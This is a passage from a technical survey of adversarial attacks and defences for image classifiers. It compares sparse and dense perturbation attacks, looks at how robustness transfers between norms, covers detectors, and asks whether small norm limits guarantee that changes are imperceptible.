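| Random | 410 | 0.5% | 0.96 | 0.006 (1.5 steps) |
| Least likely | 5,200 | 5.8% | 2.22 | 0.01 (2.6 steps) |

An attacker can therefore fool the same network either by changing one pixel in about 1,900 or by changing the whole picture by about one brightness step. Harder targets seem to enlarge sparse perturbations much more than dense ones. Aiming for the least likely class instead of any wrong class multiplies the number of changed pixels by 108, the l2 length by 7 and the largest change by 2.5. Part of the difference arises because k pixels that each change by the same amount have an l2 length proportional to √k, and √108 is about 10, which is much closer to 7. The rest probably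 reflects diminishing returns, since the attack uses the most sensitive pixels first.

A dense perturbation resembles faint noise over the whole picture, while a sparse one is a scatter of dots, usually in colours that clash with their surroundings. Experiments with blank images suggest that a better search leaves fewer recognisable shapes. When Papernot and colleagues started JSMA from an empty image, people could clearly recognise the target digit for 0, 2, 3 and 5. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attacks, starting from an all-black image, and none of the digits was recognisable.

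### Searching with scores alone

The one-pixel attack by Su and colleagues needs only the network's probabilities. It describes each possible attack by five numbers, the two coordinates of a pixel and its new red, green and blue intensities, and improves them by differential evolution:

1. Create 400 random candidates.
2. Make a new candidate for each old one by combining three others at random. The usual formula adds half the difference between two of them to the third.
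3. Query the network, and keep the new candidate only if it does better than the old one.
4. Repeat for up to 100 rounds, or stop early once the attack has clearly succeeded.

The headline success rates of 64% to 73% against three CIFAR-10 networks come from a version of the test set with added distortions, and the sample included pictures that the networks already misclassified. On the original test set, using only correctly classified pictures, the rates were 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4%. Against AlexNet, the attack succeeded on about 16% of 150 ImageNet pictures.

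The one-pixel attack changes its chosen pixel by a large amount. In the main experiment, successful attacks on one network moved each colour of that pixel by an average of 123 of the 255 brightness steps. The average l2 length of these changes was therefore at least 0.84, more than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. FGSM succeeded on over 90% of pictures for two of the same architectures, but it changed all 1,024 pixels.

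Su and colleagues suggest that their result makes the linear explanation of adversarial examples less necessary, because changing a single pixel can fool a network without many small effects adding up. This is weak evidence against that explanation, which concerns changes too small to matter individually, because a one-pixel attack can move the pixel halfway across its range.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, extend the idea to more pixels with CornerSearch, which first tests every pixel at the eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each either 0 or 1. For a CIFAR-10 picture this takes 8,192 queries. The attack then ranks these one-pixel changes by how far each moves the scores towards a wrong class, and tries random combinations of the top 100, choosing higher-ranked changes more often. It starts with combinations of two pixels and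 allows more only when these fail.

The table shows results for one network architecture, trained separately on MNIST and CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Uses gradients | MNIST success | MNIST median pixels | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 median pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | Yes | 99.6% | 46 | 100% | 47 |
| Carlini–Wagner, l0 | Yes | 87.9% | 44 | 100% | 11 |
| CornerSearch | No | 97.4% | 7 | 99.6% | 2 |

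Surprisingly, CornerSearch needed the fewest pixels without using gradients. It measures the effect of the large changes that a sparse attack makes, whereas gradients describe the effect of a tiny change. But the MNIST result for the Carlini–Wagner attack looks suspiciously poor. On their own MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner succeeded every time and needed an average of only 8.5 pixels for the easiest wrong digit. Croce and Hein used a library's version of the attack on a different network, and either difference could explain the gap.

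On larger pictures, the first stage of CornerSearch alone takes hundreds of thousands of queries. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a random search that needs fewer. Like Square Attack, it uses only the target's scores, but it fixes the number of changed pixels at k and searches over their positions and colours. Croce and colleagues report that its untargeted version outperformed all earlier black-box and white-box l0 attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Sparse-RS can also confine the changes to a square patch or to a frame around the edge. It had very high success rates on 224 × 224 pictures with a patch of 20 × 20 pixels and with a frame two pixels wide.

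### Projecting onto a pixel budget

Croce and Hein also adapted PGD to a limit of k pixels. After each gradient step, their attack clips the colours to the valid range, then keeps the changes to k pixels and resets all the others. To project correctly, it has to keep the pixels for which a reset would move the image furthest from where the step left it. For pixel i, with original colours xᵢ, colours yᵢ after the step and clipped colours zᵢ, it computes:

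- gain = ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖² − ‖yᵢ − zᵢ‖²

The k pixels with the largest gains keep their clipped colours. If a step keeps a pixel within the valid range, the gain is the squared size of the change. But if a step takes a grey pixel from 0.9 to 1.4, which clips to 1, the gain is 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09, the same as for an unclipped change of 0.3. A mid-grey pixel that changed by 0.35 would therefore take priority over it.

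This attack is fast. With 20 steps and ten restarts, it beat CornerSearch on MNIST when allowed to change at least four pixels, and came close to it on CIFAR-10. On a reduced version of ImageNet with a budget of 100 pixels, it succeeded on 39.3% of pictures, compared with 64.0% for CornerSearch. A likely weakness is that each projection discards small changes, so a pixel outside the current set can enter it only if a single step changes that pixel a lot.

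### Smoothing the count

σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth function that has a gradient:

- smooth count = Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.3 contributes 0.99 to the sum, a change of 0.1 contributes 0.91, and a change of 0.01 contributes only 0.09. The slope is steepest for changes of about 0.02 and close to zero for large ones. Gradient descent therefore pushes small changes towards zero and barely affects large ones, which doesn't happen with an l1 or l2 penalty.

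The attack runs for 1,000 steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the logit margin, which counts as zero once the network is wrong, plus the smooth count divided by the number of input values.
2. Scale the gradient so that its largest entry is 1, take a step, and clip to the valid pixel range.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. At the start, τ is 0.3.
4. If the image still fools the network, raise τ slightly. Otherwise, lower it.
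5. Reduce the step size, and remember the successful perturbation with the fewest changes so far.

The threshold is essential because, in tests without it, the smooth count led the attack to change every input value by a small amount. The threshold also serves the same purpose as the constant c in the Carlini–Wagner attack, but it adjusts automatically during a single run.

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with fixed-budget attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They counted input values here, not pixels. The table gives success rates:

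| Attack | 24 values | 50 values | 100 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD for l0 | 38.18% | 59.67% | 87.19% |
| Sparse-RS | 72.51% | 86.59% | 94.28% |
| σ-zero | 77.08% | 95.33% | 99.95% |

Sparse-RS does well here for an attack that uses only scores, and on one MNIST network it slightly beat σ-zero at 24 values (98.92% to 98.11%). In most settings, σ-zero beat Sparse-PGD, a newer attack that uses gradients.

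Among attacks that search for the smallest number of changes, the l0 version of the Brendel–Bethge attack came closest to σ-zero. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-18, the Brendel–Bethge attack changed a median of 7 of the 150,528 input values and took 232 seconds per picture, while σ-zero changed a median of 5 and took 1.2 seconds. These medians are slightly low because a picture that the network already misclassifies counts as needing no changes.

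*AttackBench* also puts σ-zero well ahead. Cinà and colleagues scored it at 98.4 out of 100 on CIFAR-10 and 99.8 on ImageNet, while PGD for l0 scored 66.7 and 39.2. Cinà led the work on both σ-zero and the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful. The benchmark also left out attacks that don't use gradients, such as Sparse-RS.

### Pixels or input values?

The choice between counting pixels and counting input values can change the ranking of attacks. Césaire and colleagues introduced VFGA, a sparse attack that changes one input value at a time. At each step, it uses the gradient to pick the most promising value to raise and the most promising one to lower, tries ten random amounts for each, and keeps the best result. They tested it on Inception v3, in the untargeted setting:

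| Attack | Success | Mean values changed | Median values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brendel–Bethge, l0 | 100% | 44 | 37 |
| VFGA | 100% | 198 | 64 |
| Sparse-RS, 100 pixels | 100% | 297 | 300 |

Césaire and colleagues conclude that VFGA does better than Sparse-RS when both always succeed. But Sparse-RS chooses whole pixels and usually changes all three colour values in each, so its average of 297 values corresponds to about 100 pixels. VFGA's average of 198 values could be spread over 66 to 198 pixels, so it could have changed more pixels on average than Sparse-RS, although its median of 64 values means it changed fewer on a typical picture.

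The set-up also puts Sparse-RS at a disadvantage. Sparse-RS uses its full budget on every picture, and the researchers set that budget high enough for it to succeed on even the hardest one, whereas VFGA stops as soon as it fools the network.

On the same architecture, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed an average of 48 pixels, or between 48 and 144 values, so the Brendel–Bethge attack did at least as well. For random target classes, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed an average of 410 pixels, or at most 1,230 values, compared with 2,149 for VFGA and 2,899 for Sparse-RS. The tests used different pictures and copies of the network, so only the large gaps are meaningful.

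### Attacks between sparse and dense

An l1 limit avoids the hardest parts of the sparse search because its allowed set is convex, and it still tends to favour a few large changes. EAD, the elastic-net attack, adds an l1 penalty to the l2 penalty of the Carlini–Wagner attack. After each gradient step, it shrinks every change by a fixed amount and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. The l1 penalty therefore removes small changes, while the l2 penalty discourages very large ones.

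The l1-APGD attack is a version of Auto-PGD for a fixed l1 budget. Ordinary Auto-PGD applies the budget and then clips to the pixel range, which can leave part of the budget unused. Duhme and colleagues describe l1-APGD as taking the pixel range into account during the search.

EAD's median counts, from the σ-zero experiments, fall between those of sparse and dense attacks:

| Network | Input values | σ-zero | EAD |
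|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 784 | 16 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 3,072 | 11 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for l1 robustness | 3,072 | 32 | 800 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-18 | 150,528 | 5 | 460 |

A dense attack would change nearly all the values in each case. EAD changed 0.3% of them on the ImageNet network but 26% on the network trained for l1 robustness, so an l1 attack can be nearly as sparse as an l0 attack or fairly dense, depending on the network. Comparing attacks by the number of changed values also puts EAD at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it is designed to keep the total change small rather than the number of changes.

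EAD isn't the strongest l1 attack either. In *AttackBench*, it scored about 70 on CIFAR-10, while l1-APGD scored 90.9 and PDPGD, the attack with the self-adjusting penalty, scored 93.2. The gap was smaller on ImageNet, where EAD scored 90.7, l1-APGD 98 and PDPGD 97.3.

### Measuring degrees of sparsity

A change of a millionth adds as much to the l0 count as a change from black to white, so the count doesn't distinguish an almost sparse perturbation from a dense one. Duhme and colleagues instead use two measures of how unevenly a perturbation's total change is spread. Neither measure depends on the signs of the changes or their overall size.

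The Hoyer measure compares the l1 and l2 norms of a perturbation with N values:

- Hoyer = (√N − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√N − 1)

If no gradient is zero and no pixel reaches the end of its range, FGSM changes all N values by ε. The l1 norm is then Nε and the l2 norm is √N·ε, so the ratio of l1 to l2 is √N and the Hoyer measure is 0. If only one value changes, the two norms are equal, so the ratio and the Hoyer measure are both 1.

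The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, sorts the sizes of the changes from smallest to largest, c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ c_N:

- Gini = 1 − 2 Σₖ (cₖ/‖c‖₁) · (N − k + ½)/N

If n of the N values change by the same amount and the rest stay fixed, this simplifies to 1 − n/N. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, the measures give:

| Perturbation | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|
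| All 3,072 values change equally (FGSM) | 0 | 0 |
| All values change, with sizes from a bell curve | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 values change equally | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 100 values change equally | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 10 values change equally | 0.96 | 0.997 |
| One value changes | 1 | 0.9997 |

The second row approximates a single l2 gradient step when the gradient's entries follow a normal distribution. Such a step is dense by the l0 count, but its changes vary more in size than those of an FGSM step. The Gini index is almost the same for 10 changes as for one, while the Hoyer measure differs a little more.

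### Varying the norm from l1 to l2

The l1 and l2 norms are the lp norms with p = 1 and p = 2, and Duhme and colleagues tested values of p between them. For a linear loss, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, the best step under an lp limit with p above 1 changes each value by an amount proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)), where g is the gradient. For the gradient (4, −2, 1, 1), the sizes of the changes are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 : 1 at p = 2, 16 : 4 : 1 : 1 at p = 1.5, and 1,048,576 : 1,024 : 1 : 1 at p = 1.1. Lowering p therefore gradually concentrates the change on the values with the largest gradients, but every value with a nonzero gradient still changes.

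The study used nine image classifiers, five of them convolutional networks and four transformers. The researchers trained each on four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, flower photographs and German traffic signs), both normally and with adversarial training. They raised p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 and added p = 1.01. They set every budget to cause the same relative fall in accuracy, which made the perturbations comparable across norms.

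They also measured smoothness, meaning how gradually the perturbation varies between neighbouring pixels. For two of their measures, they smoothed the perturbation, by blurring it or removing fine detail, and recorded how much it changed. For a third, they tested how well the values and slopes at neighbouring pixels predict the value at each pixel.

As p rose, the perturbations generally became less sparse and smoother. Smoothness levelled off at about p = 1.4, and sparsity fell fastest between 1.4 and 1.8. To find the best balance, the researchers rescaled all five measures to run from 0 to 1 and chose the p that made the lowest score as high as possible. The best p was about 1.3 for convolutional networks and usually 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers, where it varied more. One transformer's best value rose from 1.3 to 1.7 after adversarial training. The researchers recommend values of p from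 1.3 to 1.5.

It is not very surprising that neither l1 nor l2 gives the best balance, because when some scores fall with p and others rise, a rule that maximises the lowest score will almost always pick a value in between. If both groups of scores changed linearly, the rule would pick exactly 1.5. Rescaling also stretches each measure over the full range from 0 to 1, however little it varied. The more informative result is that smoothness rises early as p increases, so an attacker can gain most of it before losing much sparsity.

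The results at p = 1 are hard to interpret because the researchers switched from Auto-Frank-Wolfe to l1-APGD there. They describe the l1-APGD perturbations as sparser than those at p = 1.01 in one passage and less sparse in another, and for most networks only the second description fits the pixel counts. On normally trained networks, l1-APGD also concentrated its changes more on the main object in the example pictures. Because l1-APGD works only at p = 1, the two algorithms cannot be compared at several values of p close to 1, which would have helped separate the effect of the norm from that of the method.

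## Whether robustness under one norm carries over to another

Most published robustness figures apply to one norm and one budget, but an attacker can choose a different norm or budget. A network that withstands changes of up to 8/255 to every value might still fail when a few pixels change completely. Geometry guarantees that some robustness carries over between norms, though usually too little to be useful, and any further carryover depends on the network.

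### What one guarantee implies about another

The set of perturbations within a budget is called a ball. If one ball lies inside another, a network that resists everything in the larger one also resists everything in the smaller one. For any perturbation δ of d values:

- ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d · ‖δ‖∞

At the same ε, the l1 ball lies inside the l2 ball, which lies inside the l-infinity ball. In d dimensions, the largest l-infinity ball that fits inside the l2 ball has radius ε/√d, and the largest that fits inside the l1 ball has radius ε/d.

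A limit on the number of changed pixels is harder to compare with the other norms, because it doesn't limit the size of each change. Changing k colour pixels alters up to 3k values by up to 1 each, so the l1 norm of the change is at most 3k. Robustness at an l1 limit of 12 therefore covers any change to four pixels. Robustness under a pixel limit gives no similar guarantee against dense perturbations, because even the faintest one changes more pixels than the limit allows.

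The table shows what robustness at common CIFAR-10 budgets guarantees under the other limits.

| Robust to every perturbation within | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | None |
| l2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| l1, 12 | 1/255 | 0.22 | 12 | 4 |
| 20 pixels | None | None | None | 20 |

Robustness to l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 guarantees robustness to l2 perturbations only up to a sixteenth of the usual l2 budget, and to l1 perturbations only up to about 0.3% of the usual l1 budget. A network may resist much larger l2 and l1 perturbations, but only experiments can show whether it does.

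### Are l2 attacks weaker than l-infinity attacks?

The 2026 revision of a paper by Khan and Krawczyk (2025), *Towards Adversarial Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification in DINOv2-based Few-Shot Anomaly Detection*, calls l2 attacks "structurally weaker" than l-infinity attacks at comparable nominal budgets. The researchers studied a system that looks for faulty industrial products by comparing each photograph with a few pictures of normal ones. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a faulty product gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one, so 50% is chance. These are the results for three image collections, with four normal examples and the researchers' own defence:

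| Collection | Unaltered | PGD, l-infinity 8/255 | PGD, l2 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.7% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
| VisA | 89.5% | 61.8% | 84.3% |
| MPDD | 76.3% | 59.4% | 73.3% |

The l2 attack did much less damage, but the two budgets aren't comparable. The pictures have 448 × 448 pixels, or 602,112 values. Spread evenly, an l2 budget of 64/255 changes each value by 0.08 of a brightness step (1/255). The l-infinity budget lets every value change by 8 steps, for an l2 length of about 24, which is 97 times the l2 budget. With the same two budgets, the ratio would be about 48 for 224 × 224 pictures and about 7 for CIFAR-10.

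Khan and Krawczyk explain the difference by saying that an l2 limit spreads the change over all pixels instead of letting each one reach its maximum. But an l2 limit doesn't force an attack to spread its changes. The l2 limit here would let an attack change a single value by 64 steps, eight times the l-infinity limit.

Whether l2 or l-infinity attacks are stronger depends on their budgets. If ε is the same in both norms, the l2 ball lies inside the l-infinity ball, so the best l2 attack is no stronger than the best l-infinity attack. With an l2 budget of 24.4 on these images, the l2 ball would contain the l-infinity ball, and the best l2 attack would be at least as strong.

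### Dense training against l2 attacks

On CIFAR-10, l-infinity training gives considerable l2 robustness. The median l2 size of the perturbations DDN found was about five times as large for the l-infinity-trained network of Mądry and colleagues as for an ordinary one, though the networks differ in other ways. At an l2 limit of 0.5, the l-infinity-trained network was only 11.5 points less accurate than the one trained on DDN examples. Both results are far better than the geometric guarantee.

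On MNIST, much less robustness carried over. The l-infinity-trained network that Square Attack reduced to 16.7% accuracy failed at an l2 budget of 2, which is enough to turn four pixels from black to white. This may be partly because first-layer filters like those in the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues don't stop large changes to a few pixels.

### SparseFool and the cost of a few more pixels

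Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, tested whether l-infinity training also protects against sparse attacks. Their attack uses DeepFool to locate the decision boundary, then looks for a sparse way to reach it:

1. Run DeepFool to find a nearby boundary point, and compute the direction w perpendicular to the boundary there.
2. Treat the boundary as flat. Change the value with the largest entry in w until the image reaches the boundary or the value reaches the end of its range.
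3. If the image hasn't reached the boundary, do the same with the next largest entry, and so on.
4. If the network still predicts the original class, start again from the new image.

Suppose w = (5, 3, 1) and the correct class's lead has to fall by 4. If the first value can move by only 0.5, moving it that far lowers the lead by 2.5. Moving the second value by 0.5 lowers it by the remaining 1.5, so the third can stay the same.

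The attack has to keep pixel values within the valid range throughout. An l1 version of DeepFool that ignored the range fooled a VGG-16 network on almost every ImageNet picture by changing 0.037% of the pixels. Clipping the finished pictures to the valid range reduced the success rate to 13%.

On an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, SparseFool changed a median of 1.27% of the pixels, or about 13. After l-infinity training, the median rose to 2.44%, or about 25. Modas and colleagues conclude that the training did not significantly improve robustness to sparse perturbations.

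Doubling the number of pixels is a modest improvement compared with the roughly fivefold increase in l2 distance. If each pixel changes by the same amount, doubling their number increases the l2 length by a factor of only 1.4. SparseFool also overestimates how many pixels an attacker needs. In a test on 100 pictures with the ordinary network, a version of the one-pixel attack that adds pixels until it succeeds changed a median of only 0.2% of the pixels, or about two. A stronger attack might therefore find a different ratio between the two networks.

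### Sparse-PGD and training against sparse attacks

Stronger sparse attacks make dense training look worse. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, write the perturbation as a colour change for every pixel multiplied by a mask, which is 1 for the k pixels that actually change and 0 for the rest. The attack updates both parts at each step:

1. Move the colour changes by the sign of the gradient, as in l-infinity PGD, and clip them to the valid pixel range.
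2. Keep a score for every pixel, and adjust the scores in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Set the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores.
4. If the mask stays the same for three steps and the attack still hasn't succeeded, choose new random scores.

Unlike the earlier PGD for l0, Sparse-PGD keeps each pixel's score between steps, so the score can build up over many steps before the pixel enters the mask. One version of the attack updates the colours of only the chosen pixels, which refines the current choice. Another updates the colours of all pixels, which makes it easier to switch to new ones.

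Zhong and Liu combined both versions with Sparse-RS and gave each attack 10,000 steps. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attack can change 20 pixels. The Sparse-PGD column gives the result of the stronger version for each network.

| Training | Unaltered | PGD for l0 | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
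| l-infinity, 8/255 (four networks) | 84.6–92.4% | 21.4–29.3% | 9.0–9.9% | 6.1–8.5% | 5.3–6.7% |
| l2, 0.5 (four networks) | 89.8–95.2% | 17.2–31.8% | 5.8–15.8% | 10.5–18.8% | 4.9–14.1% |
| l1, 12 (two networks) | 76.2–80.7% | 37.1–39.8% | 17.9–18.1% | 24.6–25.0% | 16.8–16.9% |
| PGD for l0 (two networks) | 77.5–90.0% | 56.0–61.1% | 9.9–27.3% | 2.9–4.9% | 2.4–4.5% |
| Sparse-PGD, standard | 84.5% | 78.0% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
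| Sparse-PGD with TRADES | 89.8% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

(TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its altered version.)

Training in l-infinity gave almost no protection at this budget. Training in l1 did best among the first three norms, as expected from its closer relation to sparse changes, but even those networks failed on most images. Their failures aren't surprising, since changing 20 pixels can produce an l1 norm of up to 60, five times their training budget.

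Although the older PGD for l0 is a sparse attack, the networks trained on it did worse than the l-infinity networks. They kept 56% to 61% accuracy under that attack but less than 5% under all the attacks combined. Networks trained with FGSM failed in the same way against PGD.

Training on Sparse-PGD worked much better, partly because the attack is effective in only 20 steps. Zhong and Liu also trained with a larger pixel budget than the one they tested. However, the standard version kept 75.3% accuracy under Sparse-PGD and only 36.2% under Sparse-RS. When a black-box attack beats a white-box one by this much, it is a sign of gradient masking. The gap doesn't prove masking, because gradients predict the effect of large changes poorly even without it, but I would treat even the 61.7% as a loose upper bound.

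### When two kinds of robustness conflict

Better training may not be enough to make a model robust to every kind of attack at once. In 2019, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proved that robustness to l-infinity and l1 attacks can conflict, using a simple two-class statistical problem.

In a version with specific numbers, the first input value equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Another 10,000 values each have an average of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1. Each of these is almost useless alone, but their sum has an average of 300y and a standard deviation of only 100. Consider an l-infinity budget of 0.06 and an l1 budget of 2:

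| Classifier | Unaltered | l-infinity attack | l1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the first value | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Uses the sum of the others | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The l-infinity attack can't reverse the sign of the first value but can shift the sum by 600, from an average of 300 to −300. The l1 attack can flip the first value from 1 to −1 but can shift the sum by only 2.

No classifier can resist both attacks. On examples of class +1, the l-infinity attack can lower each of the 10,000 weak values by 0.06. The first value is still +1 in 95% of these examples, while the others now average −0.03. On examples of class −1, the l1 attack can reverse the first value. It is then +1 in 95% of these examples, and the others also average −0.03. The two groups now have the same distribution but different correct answers, so a classifier can gain accuracy on one only by losing it on the other.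 The same holds with the classes swapped. The accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer also reaches that total.

The conflict depends on the budgets. If the l-infinity budget were 0.01, the attack would lower the sum's average only from 300 to 200. The second classifier would then keep about 97.7% accuracy under that attack and 99.9% under the l1 attack. The theorem shows that a conflict is possible, but not that one exists for photographs at the usual budgets. People can recognise most photographs after either kind of change, which suggests that images contain features that resist both.

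Tramèr and Boneh found a trade-off in practice. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, no network they trained against several kinds of attack matched the robustness of networks trained against each kind separately. Joint training against l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks on MNIST reached only about 50% accuracy, which they attributed to gradient masking.

### Training on several norms at once

The simplest way to train for several norms is to run one attack per norm on each image, then train the network on either all the attacked images or only the one with the highest loss. This multiplies the computation needed for the attacks. Researchers usually measure robustness to several norms by joint robust accuracy, which counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. If a network has 50% accuracy under each of two norms, its joint accuracy can be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

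In 2022, Croce and Hein reduced the cost by training only on l1 and l-infinity attacks. The reasoning is easiest to see for a linear classifier with weights w, whose distance to the boundary is its score divided by ‖w‖∞ in l1, ‖w‖₂ in l2 and ‖w‖₁ in l-infinity. Since ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁ · ‖w‖∞, the l2 distance is at least:

- √(l1 distance × l-infinity distance)

A linear classifier that resists an l1 budget of 12 and an l-infinity budget of 8/255 must also resist an l2 budget of √(12 × 8/255) = 0.61. That is more than the usual l2 budget of 0.5, whereas the l1 guarantee alone gives only 0.22. Neural networks aren't linear, so this gives a reason to expect l2 robustness but doesn't prove it.

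Croce and Hein also found that fine-tuning could make a network that was already robust in one norm robust in all three. This took three passes through the training data on CIFAR-10, or one on ImageNet. Their best joint accuracy on CIFAR-10 was just over 51%, at 8/255 in l-infinity, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1. In 2024, RAMP raised this to 53.3% and reached 29.1% on ImageNet. The best single-norm network on the leaderboard at about that time had 71% in l-infinity alone, though differences in network size and training data probably explain part of the gap. The joint figures also leave out l0 attacks, against which dense training did very badly.

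### Detecting dense and sparse attacks

The performance of detectors, which try to flag altered images instead of classifying them correctly, can also depend on the kind of attack. In *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, Li, Wang and Wu (2020) trained one detector on the gradient of the classifier's loss and another on the pixels themselves. On CIFAR-10, the gradient detector had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on the l2 attacks DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and DDN, but only 0.64 on targeted l-infinity PGD. The pixel detector had an AUROC of 1.00 on PGD and about 0.50, no better than chance, on the l2 attacks. Using whichever detector was more confident gave at least 0.98 on every attack.

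Li and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the norm, but their experiment can't separate the effect of the norm from that of the attack type. Their l2 attacks were all minimum-norm attacks, while their l-infinity attacks used a fixed budget. Minimum-norm attacks stop near the boundary, where the cross-entropy gradient is large, but PGD can continue to points where the gradient is small again. An l2 version of PGD with a generous budget might therefore also evade the gradient detector.

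The combined detector also did worse against attacks designed to evade it. Targeted DDN succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, with l2 perturbations averaging 0.618, compared with 0.45 without the detector. Li and colleagues dispute that this counts as a failure, because the perturbations were larger and the attack took about 40 hours for 10,000 images instead of one hour. But that is about 14 seconds per image, and a perturbation with an l2 length of 0.618, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by less than three brightness steps.

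Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, describe a more recent detector that compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones. It measures how widely the network's internal features spread across the batch, and how much each image's features vary when it adds random noise to the image. To decide whether a difference is large enough, it repeatedly shuffles the clean and incoming images together and recomputes the difference. It flags the batch if the original difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, which limits false alarms to about 5%.

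This detector did face attacks aimed at it. Zhou and colleagues modified PGD to raise the classifier's loss while making the batch look as normal as possible to the detector. The table shows the share of adversarial batches that it caught on CIFAR-10 at 4/255:

| Images in the batch | Ordinary PGD | PGD aimed at the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 81.8% |
| 20 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

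Combining the two measures mattered, because the spread of the features alone detected every batch of ten under ordinary PGD but only 18.6% of batches under the modified attack.

Against ordinary l2 attacks, the detector caught nearly all batches of 50 images once the budget reached about 64/255. Zhou and colleagues also tested it on l1 attacks and on sparse attacks made with Sparse-PGD, but the modified attack in the table had an l-infinity limit, so it doesn't show how well the detector would resist a sparse attack designed to evade it. An attacker can also hide adversarial images among ordinary ones. When only 10 of the 50 images were adversarial, the detector caught 35% of batches made with ordinary PGD at 4/255.

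## Whether a small norm means an invisible change

Tests under a norm limit rely on the assumption that nobody can see the change if ε is small enough. The correct label then stays the same, so a model that changes its answer must be wrong. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this label propagation. Someone who knows the label of one photograph can label every picture within ε of it. Strictly, people only have to give the altered picture the same label, even if they can see the change. This is easier to satisfy, since most people can recognise a dog through visible noise.

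### Large changes that people barely notice

Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is a large change in any of the usual norms. In a CIFAR-10-sized picture of black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift changes all 3,072 values by the full range. The picture looks the same, but the l2 length of the change is 55.4, the largest possible.

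In real photographs too, a slight rotation and shift can produce a change with a large norm. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two small pictures that fooled a network after being transformed this way. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the l2 length of the change was at least 15.8, and the largest change to any value was at least 0.87. Both the l2 length and the largest change are about 30 times the usual CIFAR-10 budgets.

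A norm limit therefore excludes some attacks that people would not notice. This makes the test incomplete, but the original label could still be correct for every image within the limit. It is wrong only if a small perturbation can change what the picture shows.

### Small changes that alter the label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such perturbations on MNIST. In an invariance-based adversarial example, people change their answer and the model doesn't. The method works as follows:

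1. Take a test digit, such as an 8.
2. Search the images of other digits for the closest one, allowing small rotations and shifts.
3. Change the test digit towards that image. The l0 version splits the difference into groups of pixels and applies only some of them, while the l-infinity version uses its whole budget.

One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as a success if at least 70% of the viewers chose the same new digit.

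| Limit | Success, automatic | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| l0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | – |
| l-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| l-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The researchers then gave several networks the automatic examples that had changed people's answers. The table shows how often each network agreed with the new human label:

| Network | l0 | l-infinity, 0.3 | l-infinity, 0.4 |
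|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| PGD training, l-infinity 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| PGD training, l2 budget of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Some of these percentages come from few images, but the robust networks did worse in every column. In another test, networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often, because training had made them ignore changes that people consider meaningful.

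A correct mathematical proof of robustness can still guarantee the wrong label if a change within the norm limit alters what people see in the image. One certified network provably kept the original label for 87% of MNIST test images under any l-infinity change up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated examples at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

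MNIST budgets are unusually large, however, and a limit of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual one for CIFAR-10.

### Can it happen to photographs?

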